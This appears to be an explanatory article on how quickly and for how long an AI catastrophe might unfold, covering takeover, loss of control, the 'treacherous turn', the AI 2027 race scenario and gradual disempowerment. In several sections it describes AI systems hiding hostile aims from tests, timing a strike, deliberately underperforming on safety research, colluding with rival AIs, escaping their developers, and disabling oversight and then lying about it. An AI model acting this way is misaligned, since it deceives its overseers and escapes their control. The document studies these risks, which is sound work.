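# Speed and persistence of AI catastrophes, and what they mean for survival

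## What do speed and duration mean for a catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Researchers have proposed many possible causes, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI is unusual among these because the people who worry about it disagree about what the catastrophe would look like. Some describe machines seizing power within days, while others describe people handing over work and decisions for decades until they no longer control their own societies, with no single disaster along the way.

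A catastrophe's speed and duration matter to anyone who wants to prepare for it. A refuge is a place designed to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and help civilization recover. A refuge with two years of food suits a danger that fades within two years, but it is much less useful if the danger outlasts the food. In a very slow decline, nobody would know when to go inside.

### Endpoints

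Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen even if people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints.

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count as extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations would all die, including those that depend least on modern infrastructure. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its own course and every realistic means of regaining it, though people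 could still be numerous, healthy and rich.

A recoverable disaster differs from all three, even if it is terrible and lasts a very long time. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that duration and recoverability are different properties. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and survivors need not rebuild today's institutions or technology for it to count as a recovery. A failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. A claim of permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence of great harm.

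They also write the risk as a sum, which is useful when thinking about refuges. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the arrival at one or more of the three endpoints, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 10% and Q is 80%. The first term is then 2%, and preparations that raised Q to 90% would halve it. They would not reduce the second term, which covers outcomes that happen without such a catastrophe, as permanent disempowerment might. Keeping people alive raises Q only if the survivors can also rebuild and keep a say in what happens to them.

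### Takeover, rogue AI and loss of control

In a takeover, AI systems seize decisive power over the world against human wishes. A rogue AI acts outside human control and resists attempts to stop it, but it might attempt a takeover and fail, or never attempt one. Gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a rogue AI, is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

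"Loss of control" is the least settled of these terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report calls the loss active when the systems undermine control, and passive when people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer exercise meaningful oversight.

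Other definitions of loss of control are broader. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which it is enough that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They argue that a coding system already met this standard when it wiped an entire production database against explicit instructions. That incident would not have qualified under the safety report's earlier wording, which required "no clear path to regaining control".

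"Loss of control" can refer to a brief incident or a permanent condition. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) begins its emergency planning scheme with this distinction, separating cases where regaining control is extremely costly, which require a response and a recovery plan, from cases where it is impossible and planners can only act beforehand. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that loss of control is a single yes-or-no event. It argues that people may recover control, but only if they have systems at every relevant level that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

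### Four lengths of time

People who call a catastrophe "sudden" or "gradual" often conflate four lengths of time. Warning time is the time from the first signs that people could recognize and act on to the first serious harm. Onset is the time from the first serious harm to its full extent. Active danger is the period during which the cause can still harm survivors. Recovery time is how long survivors need to restore a working civilization and their influence over it, which they never do after an existential catastrophe.

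Some writing on AI risk mixes up these quantities. A *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, borrows Hemingway's line about bankruptcy to say that people would lose control of AI "Gradually, and then suddenly". The line makes sense if "gradually" describes a long build-up and "suddenly" a short onset, but a reader could as easily think it describes a slow catastrophe or a fast one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a survey of concepts, contrasts an "overt and quick takeover" with threats that accumulate up to a trigger point. "Overt" describes what people notice and "quick" describes the onset, so a takeover could be one without the other. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes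 that the European code lists high velocity and difficulty of reversal as separate features.

Stix and colleagues come closest to isolating active danger. They rate scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence covers both the difficulty of stopping the AI system from doing further damage and the difficulty of halting the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. Standing the fallen dominoes up again counts as part of recovery time instead.

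The table places five hazards against the four quantities. The entries are rough, and those for the two AI cases rest on argument alone.

| Hazard | Warning time | Onset | Active danger | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with a nuclear winter | Perhaps years of tension, then minutes after launch | Hours or days for the explosions, months or years for famine | Years, while soot dims the sun | Unknown, probably decades or more |
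| Severe pandemic | Weeks or months; almost none if infection spreads before symptoms | Months to a few years | Until immunity, treatment or isolation stops the spread | Years, or far longer if food and power systems fail |
| Climate change | Decades | Decades to centuries | Centuries or more | Centuries or more for the climate; societies may adapt sooner |
| AI takeover | Possibly none, if the systems hide their plans | Days to years, depending on the scenario | As long as the systems keep running and opposing people | Possibly without end |
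| Gradual disempowerment | Years of ambiguous signs | Years to decades | As long as people depend on the systems and cannot revise the arrangement | Anything from a few years to never |

Nuclear war resembles the faster takeover scenarios in how quickly it starts, and climate change resembles gradual disempowerment. These pairs don't match in how long the active danger lasts. The explosions of a nuclear war would be over quickly, but smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report in *Extinction of the human species* that one modeling team puts the deaths from a war between the United States and Russia at over 5 billion, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that it would leave the world much less able to cope with anything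 else.

A single nuclear war can create several dangers, each with its own timetable. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines a minor one. It simulates a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes there. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light through, while the soot blocks it. In the larger war, the soot at first more than offsets the ozone loss, and the simulation gives about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths over 15 years. The paper still treats ultraviolet radiation as a long-lasting threat that compounds cold and hunger, and it tracks the effects on cancer deaths through the next century.

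Pandemics show how warning time can vary within a single type of hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two scenarios from the literature. In a "wildfire" pandemic, disease visibly disrupts food, water, power and policing. In a "stealth" pandemic, an agent with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Onset, counted from the first serious harm, might be equally short in both. But in a stealth pandemic, there might be no visible harm until after the point of no return, when people can no longer prevent or reverse the outcome.

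Climate change is slow by every measure, and people have watched it for decades without settling what to do about it. Gradual disempowerment might be similarly slow, but its signs would be harder to recognize because each step could look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

Each length of time affects a different kind of protection. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, matches prevention to how a catastrophe starts, response to how it reaches global scale, and resilience to how it reaches everyone. A short warning time leaves less time for prevention, and a short onset leaves less time for response. Resilience has to last through the active danger and the recovery. *No Place to Hide?*, which compares regions of the world, found trade-offs between withstanding a catastrophe's immediate impact and withstanding its later consequences. It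 found no place resilient to every hazard it examined. Those hazards included nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and large cyberattacks, but not an AI takeover.

### Hazards and adversaries

Some hazards fade whatever survivors do, as when soot settles out of the air or an epidemic runs short of people to infect, so survivors who have supplies can often do well by waiting. An AI takeover could stay dangerous for longer than a nuclear winter, mainly because the threat from an adversary may not fade this way.

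Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". An AI system that seeks power, and whose objectives conflict with those of the people around it, would work against their efforts to stop it. It could change its methods when a countermeasure succeeded. While survivors waited, it could repair itself, build and learn, and it could look for them if it had a reason to.

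Gruetzemacher makes the same distinction for emergency planners. In an accidental loss of control, such as automated systems driving one another into escalating competition for energy or money, separating the systems ends the problem, much as a halt in trading stops a market crash. An adversarial system, however, adapts to the response. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, but it would be harder to stop, because a society that has forgotten how to run its own infrastructure cannot simply disconnect the systems that run it.

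The argument about adversaries holds only if AI systems plan, have objectives at odds with human ones, and are capable enough for their opposition to matter. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that gaining resources or avoiding shutdown could help a system with almost any task, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. A system might also kill people without taking any interest in them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale out of indifference to human survival. People hiding from such a system would face something more like a spreading natural hazard than a pursuer.

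Some known hazards also involve adversaries or can adapt. In a nuclear war, human adversaries may fire again. Pathogens evolve, though without foresight, and whoever released an engineered one may have another ready. In one respect an adversary is easier to deal with than the soot that causes a nuclear winter, because people can cut off what the adversary needs. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power as things that an AI system operating at global scale would depend on, and people can attack or switch off all of these.

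### Kinds of evidence

No AI catastrophe on this scale has occurred, but this is only weak evidence of safety, partly because the technology is new and partly because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Researchers therefore rely on arguments, scenarios, expert judgment, exercises in which participants play through an invented crisis, small experiments, and analogies with other disasters.

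Arguments can address the widest range of scenarios, but there is the least evidence to check them against. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, from the feasibility of powerful planning systems to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six holding by 2070 at about 5%, later raised this to more than 10%, and called the estimate highly unstable. Surveys collect many such judgments but don't make any of them more reliable. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome.

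Experiments have tested parts of this scenario. In one laboratory study described in the safety report, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 such studies on eight properties that could contribute to an active loss of control. It rated six of the properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, "weakly plausible". The evidence was contradictory on whether systems can copy themselves and keep running, and leaned slightly against their having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances.

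In the review, "weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The studies mostly used artificial settings, and none gave a strong basis for predicting real-world behavior. Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. The review also covers systems only up to mid-2025, and the strongest models have since surpassed them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still repeats the safety report's judgment that existing capabilities were insufficient for a full loss of control, but it describes the evidence for each relevant ability as growing.

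Very little has been written about how long an AI catastrophe would last. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They had meant to score severity and persistence separately, but the scenarios included so little about how long the harm would continue that they used the same figure for both.

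## How could an AI catastrophe happen suddenly?

The argument for a sudden takeover has four steps. First, AI systems quickly become much more capable. Second, one system, or several acting together, gains a lead large enough to defeat all opposition. Third, the system has a reason to hide any aims people would object to while they can still stop it. Fourth, it tries to take over once it is likely to succeed. The first three steps could take years, so even a sudden takeover could follow a long build-up. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls existential risk from such abrupt events "decisive", as opposed to risk that accumulates.

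### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world. This requires much more than being ahead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it is doubtful whether even that would have been enough for it to dominate the world.

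Whether anyone gets so far ahead depends partly on how fast AI improves once it approaches human ability. Bostrom writes the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When AI does most of the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom calls the resulting "takeoff" fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

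In past technology races, the runner-up was often a few months or years behind. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before a rival's began. One lasting decades would give rivals time to catch up, and a moderate one might or might not. Bostrom also thinks an AI would be more likely than a government to use a decisive advantage, because cost, uncertainty and internal disagreement might restrain it less.

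### Concealment

A system whose aims conflict with those of its developers has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because the developers would otherwise retrain or delete it. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when such a system grows strong and stops behaving well. The system doesn't have to be malicious, since almost any long-term aim would give it the same reason if retraining would get in the way.

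If this is right, good behavior is poor evidence of safety. Developers might, for example, think a system has a 10% chance of being hostile. They give it a test that a harmless system would always pass and that a hostile one would recognize as a test and pass 95% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only to about 9.5%. Passing a test that catches half of all hostile systems would lower it to about 5%.

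The timing of the strike depends on what the system gains and risks by waiting. Let *p* be its chance of success now, *q* its chance if it waits, and *d* the chance that people stop it in the meantime. Waiting is better if (1 − *d*) × *q* is greater than *p*. A system that could raise its chances from 60% to 90%, with a 10% risk of being stopped, does better to wait, since 0.9 × 90% is 81%. But a system whose developers are about to replace it might do better to act early, and a failed attempt could warn everyone. It might not need to act early if it expected its successor to share its aims.

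The concealment argument holds only if the system has stable long-term aims, understands that people are testing it, and deceives them consistently across many copies and tests. The system must also become good at hiding before it does anything alarming. Uuk and colleagues' review of experiments found only weak support for strategic deception in models up to mid-2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case more confidently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the systems' aims. Few such aims would be best achieved by keeping people alive, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would achieve its aims even if people tried to stop it. In their view, developers also get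 only one real try, because safety methods have to work on the first system that could kill everyone but can be tested beforehand only on less dangerous systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict the outcome without predicting the route, just as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat a novice without knowing its moves. The analogy supports their claim only if intelligence matters as much in the world as it does in chess, where both players have equal pieces and winning doesn't require building anything. In their illustrative story, the AI wins in stages. It escapes, gathers money and helpers, and releases a disease that leaves people relying on it for treatment while it builds the means to do without them.

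### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed published story of a sudden takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them.

| Stage | Dates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
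| Automating research | 2027 | Successive AI models take over OpenBrain's research, and one of them, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims |
| Winning trust | Late 2027 to 2028 | The successor, Agent-5, advises officials and military leaders, then enters the wider economy |
| Building an industrial base | 2028 to early 2030 | Special economic zones fill with factories and robots; the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1 |
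| Expanding into human areas | About three months in 2030 | Factories and solar panels spread over the prairies and icecaps |
| Killing | Hours in mid-2030 | A chemical spray triggers pathogens that have already infected almost everyone; drones hunt the survivors |

The killing takes hours, but it follows a takeover that lasts more than two years. The story puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. By the endpoints in the previous section, humanity is already permanently disempowered by then, even though the economy is booming and people are generally optimistic that holiday season. The hours also exclude the time the pathogens need to spread, which the story doesn't specify. Reaching every human is a separate problem from winning control, and the story assumes that the drones find everyone, including people in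 bunkers and submarines.

In the story, Agent-4's concealment partly fails. An older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal workings show it thinking often about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the concerns to the press in October 2027. But the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese rival is two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. A sudden strike can succeed even if some people see it coming, as long as those with the power to stop it don't act in time.

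The story is a worked example with guessed details. It makes each step easier to examine, but it isn't evidence that the steps will occur. Its writers considered 2027 one of the most likely years for an AI to outperform the best human programmers, though some of them thought it at least as likely to happen later. They also acknowledge that predicting the strategy of a system more capable than any person is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

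### What sets the pace

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two kinds of bottleneck that a skeptic could cite. Shortages of resources such as computing power could slow AI research, while building times and regulation could slow automation of the wider economy. If both mattered greatly, AI would advance over decades, with each small improvement automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, before the next. The essay disputes the research bottleneck because better software gets more out of the same chips. It attributes about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 to such algorithmic progress.

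A "software-only singularity" is a feedback loop in which AI systems make AI research more productive without more computing power. The best recent evidence about the start of such a loop comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

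This evidence has large gaps. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

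If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on software multiplied by computing power, so their growth rates add. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth and computing power kept growing at the same rate, the rate of software progress would have to triple for total growth to double. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, it rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

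Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises this to around ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but such reports can be wrong. Diminishing returns could also end the loop, which continues only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires.

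Robots and factories are slower. The human economy doubles in about twenty years. *AI 2027* assumes that an economy of robots and automated factories could at first double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold expansion, would take ten years. If the doubling time fell to a month, it would take ten months. The one-year figure relies partly on the comparison with a car factory, which doesn't make its own machine tools, chips or steel.

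If people depend on an AI and trust it, it can make up for a shortage of robots by directing their factories, giving orders through their institutions and asking permission for whatever it needs. Agent-5 does all of this, instructing human construction workers through phones and smart glasses. An AI could also seize existing infrastructure. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI agents take over the company that built them, copy themselves outside it, gain control of internet-based infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover could come long before the AI could run an economy without people, in which case it would still need many of them alive.

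### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines sharply after the METR report. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

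Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at judging which research to pursue) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched their reading of METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their results are less independent than they look. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and the group has not settled why it was wrong.

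The group has also moved its forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 it pushed back its median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Other forecasters expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) said 2047. The panel answered before the METR report, and its milestone covers far more than AI research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress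 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. That is a reason to suspect the panel's dates are too late, though 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast for 2050.

The disagreement is partly about the feedback loop itself. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to show that the loop would run for long before fizzling out, and gives 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

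Nearly all of these dates are for capabilities, not catastrophes. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from its physical effects, the point of no return, a visible takeover and the death of everyone. Years could pass between these events, and the later ones may never happen. When Patel said that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo replied that his prediction was that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slowed down substantially.

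Christiano, one of the few to estimate the probability of takeover itself, told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current course. Both figures are personal judgments. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel from the June survey thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, but such an event could be much less severe than a takeover.

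### Rivals and physical limits

Bostrom's argument is weaker if several companies and countries have similar AI systems, since none of them could then defeat all the others. But a short lead might still be enough during a takeoff. If the leader were progressing at ten times the usual pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Theft could narrow the gap, and Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to prevent it. He sees this as a further danger, though, because a company that wanted to stop and fix a dangerous system would know that someone else might already have a copy.

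Rival AI systems might also cooperate against people. In the race ending, the Chinese AI recognizes what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it instead of exposing it. This is one of the story's more doubtful steps, because two systems with different aims would have to trust each other to keep the deal, and one of them might do better by warning its human operators in return for more resources. The systems might be able to verify each other's behavior in ways that people can't, but nobody has shown this.

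Physical limits slow the build-up more than the strike. If factories take years to build, an AI that needs them must wait years, and in that time people may discover its plans or change course. The usual reply is that people would do the slow work willingly because it would make them rich. Physical limits are a stronger objection to a quick extinction than to a quick takeover, which might need little more than control of existing computers and institutions.

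### Vitalik Buterin's reply

One objection is that defenders would have AI too. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. That doesn't fit the scenario's own technology, which includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

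Buterin proposes combining several defenses against biological weapons: filtered air and germ-killing ultraviolet light, devices that tell people within hours that they are infected, sequencing that detects unknown viruses in the environment, and ways to strengthen the immune system. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick warnings by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Buterin says a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

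That is true only near the top of the range. A disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Epidemiologists usually estimate that a measles case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. Dividing those figures by 18 gives one or less, but dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread. The three factors are also rough guesses, and an AI could design a pathogen to get around the defenses. Buterin expects better technology to strengthen the defenses further, perhaps including wearable devices that make and inject treatments on the spot.

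Buterin doesn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly. The proposed defenses don't cover insect-sized killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), though Buterin thinks neither could produce such a sudden victory for an AI. A good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had much to lose.

These defenses have three preconditions. First, local authorities must be in charge of physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to hack every defense at once. Third, it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

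Buterin thinks that cybersecurity will eventually favor defenders. An attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage at first, but once such tools were widely available, developers could use them to find flaws before releasing their software. His evidence is weak: a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI-generated survey. He also concedes that many security experts are less optimistic. A stronger argument is that if millions of superintelligent copies could not write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much weaker than the story assumes.

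Buterin recommends countering AI persuasion with a less centralized flow of information and personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of a slightly weaker AI. It would be hard to get everyone to adopt these systems quickly, so politicians, civil servants and key programmers are the most important people to equip with them.

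Buterin still favors slowing the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, along with alignment research and more transparency from AI companies. But the argument is a reason not to race China or try to build a single dominant AI in the hope that it will be friendly, since a dominant AI would remove the independent defenders needed if it turned out hostile. It also makes blanket opposition to openly available AI look riskier. Buterin would put more effort into making the world harder to attack than into finding every possible attacker.

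The race ending does not meet the precondition about physical security. By 2030, Consensus-1 has replaced both countries' leading AI systems, and the institutions that might install the filters are under its influence. So the dispute is about whether anyone independent would be left to deploy filters and sensors, with AI they could trust, more than about whether those defenses work. Buterin thinks this depends on choices made over the next few years, and acknowledges that his case is stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right, there may be little time to build the defenses before they are needed.

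## How could an AI catastrophe happen gradually?

In some accounts of gradual catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until it collapses in a crisis it would once have survived. In others, people lose their influence without any visible breakdown, because the companies and governments around them no longer need them. Unlike a sudden takeover, these catastrophes don't require an AI system, or a group of them, that can defeat all opposition.

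### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes abruptly, with an accumulative one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience (its ability to absorb a disaster, keep essential services going and recover) until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually treat the smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social problems separate from existential risk.

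The process has four stages. AI systems first cause separate, local harms. These then spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Next, the harms reinforce each other. For example, a government might increase surveillance, then respond to the resulting protests with even more. Finally, society becomes so fragile that a modest shock causes several systems to fail at once.

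Eroded resilience matters because it can sharply raise the chance that every safeguard fails at once. Suppose that three independent safeguards each stop 90% of serious shocks. All three then fail together once in a thousand shocks. If each weakens until it stops only half, all three fail together once in eight shocks, or 125 times as often. Each safeguard would still work half the time, so the danger might be hard to see.

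Kasirzadeh's example, called the "perfect storm MISTER" (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement), is set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and constant surveillance discourages dissent.

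In one scenario, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to help restore order, and faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications add to the damage. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The onset takes a decade or more from the first serious harms, although the last part is quick.

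The scenario is a better explanation of how a crisis could spread than of why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the world recovered from that pandemic, and people can also send help through the same connections. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much erosion would be too much, and suggests that researchers study this with simulations. Kasirzadeh describes a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate its probability.

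### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that could happen without a crisis. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures provide much of what people want. First, people steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

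A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and has the money to pay for it because an employer needs the customer's work. If AI did all this work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

Companies would face several pressures to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose to faster rivals. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers also have to follow labor laws and pay social security contributions for people, but not for software. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes AI more necessary.

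Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. Only the absolute form directly threatens people's lives.

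The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. This limited the harm, though only weakly. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going however much it harmed people.

A nearly harmless early example is "Sydney", a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in another company's model.

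Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Their need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could replace many of these people and improve surveillance, so a government would need less cooperation from its citizens and could suppress a revolt more easily.

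Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers, who could stop those payments with a general strike. If automation cut the workers' contribution to 10%, the same strike would take away much less of the government's revenue. Citizens would still have their votes and legal rights, but they would have much less to bargain with if officials began to ignore them.

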